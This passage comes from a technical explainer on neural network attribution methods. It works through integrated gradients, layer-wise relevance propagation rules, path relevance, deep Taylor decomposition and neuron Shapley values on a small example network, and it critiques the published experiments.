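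Sundararajan and colleagues give a range of 20 to 300 steps, while Melander and colleagues used 10. The completeness check, which compares the sum of the scores with F(x) − F(x′), is a better guide than either. In the example network, h2 is on for a quarter of the path, but with 10 steps and the gradient taken at the end of each, it is on at 3 of the 10 points. The links into h2 then score −0.6 and −1.8, and the total is 0.6 instead of 1. With 50 steps, the total is 0.92. Vast and colleagues save steps by placing most of them where the output changes fastest.

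If the gap does not shrink as the number of steps grows, the program probably has a mistake. Common mistakes are computing the scores for one target and checking them against another (for example, a class score before and after conversion to a probability), forgetting to subtract the output at the reference, and choosing a layer that a skip connection bypasses. Leaving dropout on makes the total vary from run to run.

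The check should cover the connections as well as the neurons. Because y is a weighted sum of the neurons, the finite sum with 10 steps gives their scores exactly (3 and −2), so they pass the check even though the connection scores are wrong. Comparing each neuron's score with the sum of its connections' scores reveals the error (−2 against −2.4 for h2). Such comparisons cannot detect an unsuitable reference, because the scores add up correctly for any reference.

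## Scores from passing relevance backwards

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) also divides the output among the parts of a network. It works back from the output one layer at a time, dividing each neuron's share among the neurons that feed it, and needs neither a path of inputs nor an explicit reference input. *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) introduced LRP to score the pixels of a photograph, but the calculation also produces scores for the connections and hidden neurons.

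### The basic rule

The relevance of a neuron, Rⱼ, is the part of the output that the method assigns to it. The basic rule, LRP-0, has four steps:

1. Run the network on the input and store the activations. Set the relevance of the output neuron to its own value, y.
2. For each neuron j, compute what every input i contributed to its weighted sum sⱼ. This is zᵢⱼ = aᵢ · wᵢⱼ, the activation (or feature value) times the weight.
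3. Send each input the same share of the relevance as it had of the weighted sum: Rᵢ←ⱼ = (zᵢⱼ / sⱼ) · Rⱼ.
4. Add up what arrives at each neuron, Rᵢ = Σⱼ Rᵢ←ⱼ, and repeat the procedure one layer further down.

The relevance passed back along a connection is that connection's score, and a neuron's score is the total relevance it receives. One backward pass computes all of these scores.

In the example network at (1, 1, 1), h1 contributes 3 to y and h2 contributes −2. These contributions sum to 1, which is also the relevance of y, so the neurons score 3 and −2, the same as with removal and conductance. The score of 3 for h1 then splits into 2 for x1 and 1 for x2.

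### Where the bias's share goes

The weighted sum of h2 is 1 + 3 − 3 = 1, where −3 is the bias. If the bias counts as an input, the divisor in step 3 is 1, the links from x1 and x3 score −2 and −6, and the bias scores +6. If the bias is left out of the divisor, the divisor is 4 and the links score −0.5 and −1.5, which match conductance.

Bach and colleagues also mention passing the bias's relevance on to the inputs. Splitting the +6 equally changes the two link scores to +1 and −3. The connection x1→h2 then appears to raise y, although cutting it raises y by 2.

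In *Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks*, Samek, Arras and colleagues assign a share of the relevance to the bias, so the feature scores add up only approximately to the output. *Building and Interpreting Deep Similarity Models* (2020) notes that the scores add up exactly only if the biases contribute nothing, for example because the network was trained with all of them at zero.

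When the bias receives a share of the relevance, the basic rule scores neurons in ReLU networks by activation times gradient, and so has the same weaknesses as that method. The weighted sum of an active ReLU neuron equals its activation, so the division in step 3 cancels and leaves Rᵢ←ⱼ = aᵢ · wᵢⱼ · ∂y/∂aⱼ. In the redundant pair, where y = 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b) and a = b = 1, the output's bias receives all the relevance, and a and b receive none. Leaving the bias out does not help, because step 3 then divides zero by zero.

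For other activation functions, *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) proves that the rule is gradient × input with the slope of the activation function replaced by the ratio of a neuron's activation to its weighted sum. Oh's method for individual predictions uses the same ratio, so it gave the same two sets of feature scores for the example network.

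### The ε and γ rules

Step 3 can produce enormous scores of opposite sign when a neuron's inputs nearly cancel. Suppose two inputs contribute 5 and −4.9 to a neuron with a bias of 1, and the neuron's relevance is 1.1. With the bias left out, the links score 55 and −53.9. The ε rule makes the divisor larger:

Rᵢ←ⱼ = zᵢⱼ / (sⱼ ± ε) · Rⱼ

The sign before ε is the sign of sⱼ. With ε = 0.25, the two scores shrink to 15.7 and −15.4. However, some relevance disappears at every layer. At the output of the example network, the same ε gives h1 and h2 scores of 2.4 and −1.6, which add up to 0.8 instead of 1. The ε rule also fails the rescaling test, because multiplying a neuron's weights by 10 changes sⱼ but not ε.

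The γ rule favours positive contributions by enlarging the positive weights:

Rᵢ←ⱼ = aᵢ · (wᵢⱼ + γ · max(0, wᵢⱼ)) / Σₖ aₖ · (wₖⱼ + γ · max(0, wₖⱼ)) · Rⱼ

With γ = 0 this is the basic rule. As γ grows, negative contributions lose their influence, and in the limit only the positive ones receive relevance (the z⁺ rule). The related αβ rule normalizes the positive and negative contributions separately and weights them by α and −β, with α − β = 1.

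| Rule | h1 | h2 | x1→h2 | x3→h2 | Bias of h2 | x1, x2, x3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, bias takes a share | 3 | −2 | −2 | −6 | +6 | 0, 1, −6 |
| Basic, bias left out | 3 | −2 | −0.5 | −1.5 | none | 1.5, 1, −1.5 |
| Basic, bias's share split equally | 3 | −2 | +1 | −3 | none | 3, 1, −3 |
| γ = 1, bias left out | 1.5 | −0.5 | −0.125 | −0.375 | none | 0.875, 0.5, −0.375 |
| z⁺ | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | none | 0.67, 0.33, 0 |

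In every row the scores add up to y, including the bias's score where it has one. But x1's score ranges from 0 to 3, and h2 scores 0 under the z⁺ rule even though removing it raises y by 2. We therefore can't use completeness to tell which row is right. Bach and colleagues make this point with a rule that shares out relevance in proportion to the absolute size of the contributions. On the example network it would give h1 a score of 0.6 and h2 a score of 0.4, as if both neurons raised the output.

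Most users combine rules. Samek and colleagues recommend the basic rule only for simple functions, such as the last layers of an image classifier, because in deep networks the gradient's noise affects its scores. They suggest the ε rule for fully connected layers, and the γ or αβ rule for convolutional layers, where the positive and negative effects of single pixels are hard to identify. Sarpong and Commey write that such combinations describe a model's behavior more faithfully than any single rule.

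### The relevance of a path

LRP scores one neuron or one connection at a time. *Normalized Relevance Measure as a Unifying Framework* (Xiong, Schnake and colleagues, 2026) instead assigns a relevance to each path that runs from an input to an output through one neuron per layer. A path's relevance may be negative, and the relevances of all paths add up to 1. The score of any part of the network is the sum of the relevances of the paths that use it.

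The example network has four paths at (1, 1, 1). With the bias left out, which is also how Xiong and colleagues treat biases, their relevances are:

| Path | Relevance |
|---|---|
| x1→h1→y | 2 |
| x2→h1→y | 1 |
| x1→h2→y | −0.5 |
| x3→h2→y | −1.5 |

Xiong and colleagues borrow three terms from probability theory:

- Joint relevance is the total for paths that pass through all the chosen neurons. For neurons in adjacent layers it is a connection score, such as R(x1, h2) = −0.5.
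- Marginal relevance is the total for paths through a single neuron, whatever else they pass through. Here R(h2) = −0.5 − 1.5 = −2.
- Conditional relevance is the joint relevance divided by a marginal one, or 0 if the marginal is 0. For example, R(x1 | h2) = −0.5 / −2 = 0.25, so a quarter of the relevance at h2 goes to x1.

The analogy with probabilities fails when negative relevances put shares outside the range from 0 to 1. For example, 2 / 1.5, or 133%, of the relevance at x1 comes through h1, and −33% comes through h2.

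The relevance of a path is a product of conditional relevances, one for each step, times the relevance of the output neuron:

R(n₀, …, n_L) = R(n₀ | n₁) · R(n₁ | n₂) · … · R(n_{L−1} | n_L) · R(n_L)

Each factor comes from an LRP rule. For the γ rule, the factor is the input's enlarged contribution divided by the sum of all enlarged contributions to the same neuron. Xiong and colleagues require this sum to be positive at every neuron and the total relevance at the output to be positive too.

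This positive-sum condition can fail on ordinary inputs. At (1, 0, 1) the example network has h1 = 2 and h2 = 1. Their contributions to y cancel, so normalizing would mean dividing by zero, even though each neuron changes y by 2. Near such inputs the scores are defined but extreme. At (1, 0.1, 1) the output is 0.1, and h1 and h2 have relevances of 21 and −20. Normalized scores can therefore be compared across layers for one input, but not safely between inputs.

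Listing every path is impractical even for small networks. A network with 784 inputs and hidden layers of 256 and 128 neurons has about 25.7 million paths to each output. Xiong and colleagues avoid the list with message passing, a standard technique for computing probabilities in a chain of events:

1. Start with the relevance of the output neuron.
2. In any layer where some neurons have been chosen, set the messages of all the others to zero.
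3. Pass the remaining messages down, multiplying each by the conditional relevance of the link: mᵢ = Σⱼ R(i | j) · mⱼ.
4. Stop at the lowest layer with a chosen neuron and add up the messages of the chosen neurons there.

The calculation for x1→h2 starts with 1 at y, keeps only the −2 that reaches h2, and multiplies it by 0.25 to get a score of −0.5. Ordinary LRP is the special case that specifies only an input and an output. Skip connections need an extra step that copies the activations they carry through the skipped layers, so that every path visits every layer.

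### Tests on pairs of neurons

Xiong and colleagues tested joint relevance against what they call the joint contribution, which they measure by removal. For neurons A and B in different layers, it is

C(A, B) = f − f(without A) − f(without B) + f(without both)

Here f is the output. If A affects the output only through routes that don't pass through B, and B's effect does not depend on A, the terms cancel and C is zero. In the example network, with zero as the stand-in, C for an input and a hidden neuron equals the effect of cutting the link between them. C is 2 for x1 and h1, and −2 for x1 and h2.

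The researchers used VGG16 and a network with 97.7% accuracy on MNIST digits. They correlated the joint contributions with joint relevance and with three simpler scores for the same sets of neurons.

| Score | MNIST, pairs | MNIST, triples | VGG16, pairs of channels | VGG16, pairs of clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint relevance | 0.947 | 0.447 | 0.528 | 0.399 |
| Sum of ordinary relevances | 0.457 | 0.010 | 0.001 | 0.332 |
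| Removing the whole set (occlusion) | 0.196 | 0.008 | 0.043 | 0.344 |
| Sum of activations | 0.151 | 0.006 | 0.001 | 0.162 |

The MNIST pairs come from adjacent hidden layers, so the 0.947 is direct evidence about connection scores. For a small ReLU network, joint relevance appears to be a good estimate, and it takes much less computation than measuring all 32,768 pairs by removal.

The large lead over the other scores is less impressive, because the joint contribution measures interaction, which the other scores were not built to capture. In the example network, x3 and h1 are not connected, so their joint contribution is 0, but their ordinary relevances add up to 1.5, and removing both lowers y by 1. Those two numbers are reasonable measures of something other than interaction. A comparison with another connection score, such as conductance or the product of activation, weight and gradient,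 would have been fairer, but the test included neither.

The results for VGG16 cover 100 images and are weaker. The researchers applied the z⁺ rule to its convolutional layers, so any connection through which one channel inhibits another scored 0. This may partly explain the weaker results. For clusters (groups of image positions with similar activations), joint relevance did only slightly better than occlusion.

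Xiong and colleagues also show three photographs in which the most relevant pair of channels responded to a bird's head, whales' fins and a fish's body. These examples are plausible, but they do not test faithfulness.

Another experiment was meant to show why normalization matters. A recurrent network, which reads a series one step at a time, had to classify series of 100 steps in which only step 80 carried information. Normalized relevance was highest at step 80, while unnormalized relevance grew rapidly towards the start of the series. But the unnormalized version used the αβ rule with α = 1.5 and β = 0, which multiplies total relevance by 1.5 at every step, or by about 10¹⁴ over 80 steps. The total would not have grown this way under the usual requirement that α − β = 1.

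### Can the rules be derived?

The main objection to LRP is that someone has to choose the rules, and normalizing the scores does not remove it. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) calls the rule for each layer a design choice that users should justify. Samek and colleagues answer that most of the rules follow from deep Taylor decomposition. A Taylor expansion approximates a function by its value at a nearby reference point plus, for each input, the slope times the distance from that point. Deep Taylor decomposition expands one neuron at a time because a whole network's gradient is noisy and good reference points for it are hard to find.

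The derivation assumes that a neuron's relevance is its activation times a constant cⱼ. It then picks a root point ã, ideally one where the activation has just fallen to zero, and gives each input

Rᵢ←ⱼ = (aᵢ − ãᵢ) · wᵢⱼ · cⱼ

Each choice of root point produces a rule. For h2, where c = −2, some of the choices are:

| Root point (x1, x3) | x1→h2 | x3→h2 | Corresponding rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | −2 | −6 | Basic, bias takes a share |
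| (0.75, 0.75) | −0.5 | −1.5 | Basic, bias left out |
| (0.9, 0.7) | −0.2 | −1.8 | w² rule, which uses the nearest root |
| (0, 1) | −2 | 0 | No standard rule |

This makes the choice between formulas clearer by turning it into a choice of reference point. Samek and colleagues can argue, for instance, that the ε rule is more stable than the basic rule because its root lies closer to the actual input. But the theory does not determine which root to use. The last three rows all satisfy its requirements, yet they divide the −2 at h2 very differently. The first row violates them, because h2 is off at (0, 0) and its slope there is zero.

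Sixt and Landgraf (2022) prove in *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition* that the problem is general. A valid root must lie in the same linear region as the input, where the gradient is constant. If the roots stay fixed while the input varies slightly, the method reduces to the gradient times the distance from the root, which is the noisy quantity it was meant to improve on. If the roots move with the input, their derivatives enter the scores of the lower layers, and a suitable choice of roots can justify any explanation.

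They also computed the roots for 1,000 random inputs to a small untrained network. With the γ rule at γ = 1, only 38.7% of the roots had the same gradient as the input, and 13.85% produced exactly the same output as the input did, so those roots could not explain that output. One untrained network is enough to refute a general guarantee, but it does not show how often the assumptions fail in trained networks.

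People often choose rules by looking at the results. Sixt and Landgraf quote a guide to LRP that advises asking users which kind of explanation they find most understandable. This favors explanations that look plausible, whether or not they are faithful to the network. The z⁺ rule, for instance, can mislead because it produces almost the same picture for every output. All its shares are positive or zero, and multiplying many tables of such shares gives a table whose columns are nearly proportional. When Sixt and Landgraf applied the rule to a system that answers questions about images, the pictures did not visibly change for a wrong answer or a different question. Using the basic rule in the fully connected layers makes the pictures depend on the chosen class again, but they remain insensitive to the later convolutional layers. Scores for neurons near the output should be less affected, because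 the relevance has passed through fewer layers.

### Equivalent networks with different scores

As with DeepLIFT, the scores can depend on how the network is written. Suppose the example network gains a fourth input, x4 = 1, and two identical neurons, h3 = h4 = ReLU(x4), with output weights of 5 and −5. Their contributions always cancel, so x4 has no influence on y. The basic rule gives x4 a score of 5 − 5 = 0. The z⁺ rule ignores the negative contribution and gives x4 a score of 0.625, more than x1 and x2 together.

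*Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023) applied the same technique to the image classifier VGG19. The input was a grid of pictures, and each output was connected to only one of them. After a rewrite that left the network's function unchanged, the z⁺ rule assigned nearly all the relevance to pictures that were not connected to the output.

That rewrite was deliberately adversarial, but ordinary networks raise a similar problem. Many contain batch normalization layers, which rescale activations to make training more stable but interfere with LRP. *Optimizing Explanations by Network Canonization and Hyperparameter Search* (2022) merges these layers into the neighbouring weights before computing scores. *Pruning by Explaining* (2019), which uses LRP scores to decide which parts of a network to delete, acknowledges that such a rewrite may be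 necessary for the best results. Anyone who publishes LRP scores should therefore report any rewrite, the rule used for each layer, and how biases were treated.

*Relevance Propagation as Entropic Optimal Transport on Filippov Neural Networks* (2026) derives LRP scores from a single optimization problem, in an attempt to give the method a firmer theoretical basis. The solution is the flow closest to a reference flow among those that lose no relevance. Different LRP rules correspond to different reference flows, so the user still has to choose one.

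## Shapley values for neurons

Removing one neuron at a time gives misleading scores when neurons perform overlapping functions or depend on each other. Shapley values address this by averaging a neuron's effect over many versions of the network with different sets of other neurons removed. They take far more computation than removing each neuron once, and it is debatable whether an average over so many damaged networks describes the intact one.

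### Neurons as players

The calculation is the same as for features, with neurons as the employees who turn up one by one. Let v(S) be the target when the neurons in the set S work normally and a stand-in, such as zero, replaces the activation of every other neuron. The score of neuron i among n neurons is

φᵢ = (1/n!) · Σ over all orders of [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where S contains the neurons that come before i in the order. For the redundant pair, with y = min(1, a + b) and a = b = 1, there are only two orders:

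| Order | Change when a joins | Change when b joins |
|---|---|---|
| a, then b | 1 | 0 |
| b, then a | 0 | 1 |
| Average | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Removing either neuron alone had given 0. The Shapley values add up to 1, which is the effect of removing both.

In the example network at (1, 1, 1), h1 adds 3 and h2 subtracts 2 in either order, so their scores are 3 and −2. The players can also be connections. The connections from x1 and x2 to h1 score 2 and 1. h2 stays off until both of its connections are present, so whichever joins second gets the whole −2, and each scores −1 when averaged over the possible orders. Rescaling a neuron changes none of these scores.

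*Fair attribution of functional contribution in artificial and biological networks* (2004) introduced this approach as multi-perturbation Shapley value analysis. *Axiomatic scalable neurocontroller analysis via the Shapley value* (Keinan, Sandbank and colleagues, 2006) extended it to networks of up to 100 neural elements that controlled simulated foraging agents. *Analysing Neural Network Topologies* (2019) reported that deleting neurons by Shapley value left better networks of a given size than deleting them by weight.

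### The four axioms

The Shapley value is the only score that satisfies four axioms:

- **Completeness** (usually called efficiency): the scores add up to the difference in the target between the intact network and one with every neuron replaced.
- **Null player:** a neuron that never changes the target, whichever other neurons are present, scores 0.
- **Symmetry:** two neurons that have the same effect in every combination get the same score.
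- **Additivity:** if the target is the sum of two other targets, each neuron's score is the sum of its scores for those two.

The null-player axiom is hard to dispute, but its converse is false, since a player that scores 0 can still affect the target. *Dimensions of Power* (2026) gives an example with three players, in which the target is 1 if only the first is present, or only the second and third, and 0 otherwise. Adding any one of the players changes the target in some combinations, but the positive and negative effects cancel, so all three score 0.

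Additivity is more controversial. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues argue in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) that the sum of two games often has no clear meaning. For neurons, the sum usually has a clear meaning because the target is typically an average over examples. Ghorbani and Zou, in *Neuron Shapley* (2020), imagine hospitals that cannot share patient data but can each score a network's neurons and combine the scores.

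Completeness and symmetry are doubtful for neurons that cannot work without each other. If the output needs both of two neurons, removing either one from the intact network eliminates the whole output, but completeness and symmetry give each neuron only half the credit. Verdinelli and Wasserman (2023), in *Feature Importance*, see no clear reason why importance should add up when parts interact.

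Suppose a neuron q only passes on a signal computed by another neuron, p. Both get the same score, although someone looking for where the network computes the signal would credit p. Kumar and colleagues discuss a proposal, made for features, to average only over orders that put causes before their effects. For this pair, that would make the scores less useful for that purpose, because p would always join first and have no effect until q joined, so q would get the whole score.

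The scores also depend on how many neurons perform the same function. If activations are always 0 or 1, adding an exact copy of b to the redundant pair leaves y unchanged for every input. But all three neurons now score 1/3, so a's score has fallen by a third, and b and its copy together score more than b did alone. Kumar and colleagues show the same effect for duplicate features. A group of neurons can therefore be essential even if each member has a low score. *Downstream network transformations dissociate neural activity from causal functional contributions* compares this to the string section of an orchestra, where other players cover for a missing one.

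### Estimating the values from random orders

A network with 200 hidden neurons has about 10⁶⁰ subsets of neurons, so researchers estimate the scores from a sample of orders:

1. Put the neurons in a random order.
2. Start with the intact network and replace the neurons one at a time in that order, without restoring any. Record the target after each step.
3. Credit each neuron with the fall in the target at its own step.
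4. Repeat with new random orders and average the results for each neuron.

Each order takes about n evaluations of the target, and each evaluation may involve many examples. With 1,000 orders, the method takes about 1,000 times as much computation as removing each neuron once.

A completeness check does not show whether enough orders were used. The changes within every order add up exactly to the total, so even one order passes. For the redundant pair, a single order gives scores of 1 and 0, which add up correctly but are both wrong.

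### Neuron Shapley

Ghorbani and Zou made the method practical for Inception-v3, an image classifier with 17,216 filters, by adding two shortcuts. One, truncation, stops removing filters in a given order once accuracy falls below a threshold, and counts the remaining filters' contributions as 0 for that order. Removing about 10% of the filters at random was enough to break the network, so truncation saved roughly 90% of the work.

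The other shortcut treats finding the most important filters as a multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler must find the best slot machines in as few plays as possible. After each order, the program computes a confidence interval for each filter's score. It keeps sampling only the filters whose intervals contain the current 100th-highest score, since the others are already clearly inside or outside the top 100. On SqueezeNet, a smaller network, this took 8.7% as many samples as the ordinary method, and the two methods' rankings had a correlation of 0.988.

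In the paper's best-known result, replacing the 10 highest-scoring filters of Inception-v3 with their mean outputs cut its accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, from 74% to 38%. Replacing 20 cut it to 8%, and replacing 30 cut it to chance level, while replacing 20 random filters made no difference. This shows that the network depended on the top-scoring filters, but not that they performed most of the recognition, because many of them were in early layers, where damage can disrupt all the layers that follow.

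When filters were ranked by conductance, about twice as many had to be replaced to reduce accuracy by the same amount. The test favoured Shapley values because they were computed from the effect of mean replacement on accuracy, which the test also measured. The conductance scores measured each filter's contribution to the network's outputs, on only 100 images. Ghorbani and Zou report similar running times on 100 machines, 21 hours for Neuron Shapley and 19 for conductance, but they computed conductance separately for each filter. With the finite sum of Shrikumar and colleagues, 100 images and 50 steps require about 5,000 backward passes, compared with the 46 million that Ghorbani and Zou report.

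Ghorbani and Zou also used negative scores to improve a SqueezeNet trained to classify faces by gender. The network was right on only 54.7% of Black women's faces in a test set balanced by gender and race. They scored each filter by its effect on accuracy across all the groups in that set. Removing the filters with the most negative scores raised accuracy on Black women's faces to 81.9% and average accuracy from 84.9% to 91.7%. Accuracy on the original data fell only slightly.

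*Shapley Neuron Values for Continual Learning* (Vahedifar, Ray and Zhang, 2026) uses the same estimator to choose which filters to freeze while a network learns new tasks. Networks trained this way forgot less than those trained with other methods that also store no old data, which is indirect evidence that the scores identify useful filters.

### A case where single removals mislead

In *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022) compared Shapley values with the effects of single removals for every neuron and connection in a network that played the arcade game *Space Invaders*. The network had 19 neurons and 51 connections and scored 337 points on average, compared with 148 for random play.

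Removing connections one at a time ranked a loop from neuron 0 to itself as the most important, yet removing neuron 0 along with all its connections did no harm. Neuron 0 was the output for "do nothing". One input tended to activate it, and the loop suppressed it. The player froze when only the loop was removed, but played normally when the connection from that input was removed too. Shapley values gave the loop a high score and the input connection a large negative one, although removing the input connection alone had no noticeable effect.

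Fakhar and Hilgetag conclude that single removals give a biased picture. Single removals miss the conflict between the two connections, but they correctly predict the effect of removing neuron 0 from the intact network. The Shapley analysis ranked that neuron first. The conflict does not explain this, because removing the neuron removes both connections.

To find such pairs, Fakhar and Hilgetag compared the joint Shapley value of two parts with the value of each when the other is missing:

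Iᵢⱼ = φ(i and j together) − φ(i without j) − φ(j without i)

For the redundant pair this is 1 − 1 − 1 = −1, and a negative result means overlap. If the output needed both neurons, the result would be 1 − 0 − 0 = 1. The loop and the input connection had the largest positive result of all pairs.

### Regularization and weight size

In *Who Does What in Deep Learning?*, Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues (2025) applied multi-perturbation Shapley analysis to networks that classify handwritten digits. Each network had one hidden layer of 5 to 200 neurons. They trained some networks with regularization, which penalizes large weights, and some without. They repeated each setting ten times and used zero as the stand-in for a removed neuron's output.

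| 200 hidden neurons | Top 40 removed | Bottom 160 removed |
|---|---|---|
| With regularization | Accuracy falls to chance | No effect |
| Without regularization | Accuracy falls to about 50% | Slight fall |

Regularization had made the networks depend on only a few neurons. In those networks, the 40 top-ranked neurons were both necessary and sufficient for normal accuracy, so the ranking had identified the neurons the networks depended on.

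Dixit and colleagues also compared each neuron's Shapley value with the average magnitude of its incoming and outgoing weights. In unregularized networks just large enough for the task, with about 50 neurons, the correlation was close to zero. It rose in larger networks and was high at every size under L1 regularization, which penalizes the absolute values of the weights.

They suggest that in a network just large enough for its task, every neuron contributes, so weight size is a poor guide to their relative importance. In larger networks, some neurons are redundant and the important ones acquire larger weights. Regularization strengthens this pattern by shrinking weights the network does not need. It may also make different neurons' weights more comparable, since a penalty discourages the lopsided scaling that can give an unimportant ReLU neuron large weights. Weight magnitude is therefore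 a better first guess at importance in a regularized network than in a small unregularized one.

### The experts of Mixtral

Dixit and colleagues scaled the method up to the language model Mixtral 8x7B, which they count as having 56 billion parameters, by scoring large blocks of neurons. Each of the model's 32 layers contains eight of these blocks, called experts, which gives 256 players. In each layer, a router selects two experts for each token. With 1,000 random orders, the calculation took just under nine days on one GPU.

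The targets were the model's performance at arithmetic, identifying languages and naming capital cities. In the first six layers, the experts' scores were similar across all three kinds of task. In later layers, they were similar only for tasks of the same kind, such as addition and subtraction. Removing one expert in the second layer lowered average accuracy by 16% from 87.8%, while removing the seven others in that layer made little difference.

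The scores computed on plain arithmetic also predicted which experts mattered on GSM8K, a set of school math word problems that the intact model answered correctly about 65% of the time. Removing the 70 lowest-scoring experts lowered accuracy by only 14%, about as much as removing a single high-scoring expert. Removing the top 40 reduced accuracy to zero.

However, removing the five lowest-scoring experts lowered accuracy by 4% on average, while removing only the lowest one raised it slightly, so the order at the bottom is unreliable. The scores also came from small tests, with 30 sums of each type. Finding the most important expert did not require Shapley values. Removing only that expert had a large effect, so removing each expert once would have found it with 256 evaluations instead of about 256,000.

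### Replacement, target and sampling error

The choice of stand-in matters more here than for single removals because many neurons are absent at once. Dixit and colleagues use zero, while Ghorbani and Zou use the mean to preserve the average signal to later layers. *HINT* (2022) randomizes the absent neurons and retrains a classifier on the result, so it measures how much information the neurons carry about a concept rather than how the original network uses them. The stand-in also affects the total of the scores, which is the output minus its value when all the scored neurons are replaced. With the averages from the earlier two-example dataset (3 for h1 and 0.5 for h2), the scores at (1, 1, 1) are 0 and −1. They add up to −1 because y is 1 at this input and 2 when both neurons are at their means.

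Accuracy is a suitable target for finding neurons that are important to a network's overall performance, while a single output is better for explaining one prediction. The choice of target can change the ranking greatly. When Ghorbani and Zou scored filters by how much they helped an attacker fool Inception-v3, the correlation with the accuracy ranking was only 0.3.

A program that saves the outputs of each damaged network can compute the scores for any target from the same runs, so trying several targets need not take several times the computation. Dixit and colleagues compute scores this way for every pixel of generated faces, producing a map of each filter's contribution.

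Another method calculates Shapley values layer by layer and passes them back through the network. This is faster, but *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) points out that the results then depend on how the network's parameters are arranged, even if the function it computes stays the same.

The number of orders needed depends on how much a neuron's contribution varies. If the contribution has standard deviation s over m orders, the standard error of the score is s/√m. In the redundant pair, each neuron's contribution is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so s is 0.5. The standard error is 0.05 after 100 orders and 0.016 after 1,000.

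Ghorbani and Zou use a more cautious bound, which holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

|error| ≤ √(2 ln(2/δ) · s² / m) + 7R ln(2/δ) / (3(m − 1))

R is the range of possible contributions, which Ghorbani and Zou set to 1. After 3,000 orders, with δ = 0.1, the last term alone is 0.0023, or 0.23 percentage points of accuracy. The average filter in Inception-v3 can account for at most 74 / 17,216, or about 0.004 points. Ghorbani and Zou consider the bound pessimistic, but the gap is so wide that only the few filters with large scores can have a reliable rank.

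A published score should therefore come with the stand-in, the target, the number of orders and an interval for each neuron discussed. If every order uses the same examples, the interval does not include the uncertainty from the choice of examples. Fakhar and Hilgetag estimated their intervals by resampling the results 10,000 times, and made their significance tests stricter to account for the number of parts tested. Without such a correction, some of several thousand useless neurons will look important by chance.

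### Averaging over damaged networks

Verdinelli and Wasserman object that most of the models in a Shapley average are poor, and question why a score's behavior on them should matter. Their objection was about features, but it is at least as strong for neurons, because nobody retrains the network after each removal.

The example network shows how much this can matter. When the target is the earlier loss, ½(y − 1)², at (1, 1, 1), the intact network's loss is zero.

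| Order | Change in loss when h1 joins | Change in loss when h2 joins |
|---|---|---|
| h1, then h2 | +1.5 | −2 |
| h2, then h1 | −4.5 | +4 |
| Average | −1.5 | +1 |

Neuron h2 is harmful according to its Shapley value, because adding it raises the loss by 1 on average. But removing h2 from the intact network raises the loss by 2. The average includes the change in loss from adding h2 when h1 is absent, a state the network never enters in normal use.

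The reply is that a Shapley value summarizes how the target responds to many different removals and is not meant to describe any one network. Verdinelli and Wasserman themselves note that the values give the best additive approximation to v(S) over all subsets, under a particular weighting. This summary is useful for deleting many neurons or dividing credit among neurons that overlap. The approximation can still be poor, as in the redundant pair, where it predicts that y falls to 0.5 when one neuron is missing, but y stays at 1.

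This reply justifies the calculation for some purposes, but the calculation still doesn't describe the intact network. Removing h2 once takes less computation and shows more accurately whether the intact network needs it. Truncation weakens the objection in practice because Neuron Shapley ignores contributions in networks that have stopped working. Its scores therefore mostly describe Inception-v3 with fewer than a tenth of its filters missing.

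For mixture-of-experts models, the average can be limited to combinations of experts that occur. *SHAPE* (Zhang, 2026) records which experts the router selects together on a small set of examples, and scores each expert within those combinations. Three language models stayed competitive in accuracy after 20% or 40% of their experts were removed using this score. But *SHAPE* measures the value of a combination by how often the router selects it, not by its effect on the output, so an expert could score highly without improving any answer.

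## Combining connection, neuron and feature scores

Connection, neuron and feature scores divide up the same output, so an analyst can put all three in one table and check whether they agree. For a single example, signed scores agree exactly if the output is a weighted sum of the hidden neurons. They usually disagree when each score is an absolute value averaged over a dataset, the common way to rank features with SHAP.

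### A table of inputs by neurons

The table has a row for each input, a column for each hidden neuron and a connection score in each cell. These scores can be Shapley values, computed with the inputs as the players and each neuron's contribution to the output as a separate target. In the example network, the two contributions are h1 and −2·h2.

At (1, 1, 1), the cells are the same as the earlier Shapley values with the connections as players, because each input reaches a neuron only through its own connection.

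| | h1 | h2 | Feature score (row total) |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| x2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| x3 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Neuron score (column total) | 3 | −2 | 1 |

The table shows how each feature gets its score. Feature x1 scores 1 because it gains 2 through h1 and loses 1 through h2, while x2 has the same score without any loss.

It also predicts the feature scores after a neuron is deleted. Without h2, the output is just h1, and the first column (2, 1 and 0) gives the Shapley values of the smaller network. No new calculation is needed because each column came from a separate target.

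### When the signed totals agree

The column totals are correct because Shapley values are complete, and the row totals are correct because they are additive. Both arguments need an output of the form

y = b + Σₖ cₖ·hₖ(x)

where cₖ is the output weight of neuron k. The bias b never changes, so it scores 0. If an input also reaches the output directly, through a skip connection, that route needs a column of its own.

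A non-linear step after the neurons breaks the agreement between the scores. Suppose the example network ended with another ReLU, so that its output was ReLU(h1 − 2·h2). This doesn't change the output for inputs between 0 and 1, because y is never negative there, so the feature scores stay at 1, 1 and −1. But with the neurons as players, the Shapley calculation includes a state where h2 is on and h1 is off. The output in that state is now 0 instead of −2, and the neuron scores become 2 and −1. With the connections as players, the scores are 1.58, 0.92, −0.75 and −0.75. Their column totals are 2.5 and −1.5, and their row totals are 0.83, 0.92 and −0.75. All three sets of scores still add up to 1, but the column totals no longer match the neuron scores, and the row totals no longer match the feature scores.

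Conductance avoids this problem because it uses only points on the path between the reference and the input, so it still gives the neurons 3 and −2. Deep SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee proposed, computes Shapley values for small components of the network and combines them by passing DeepLIFT's ratios backwards. The totals then agree by construction, but the results only approximate the Shapley values of the whole network.

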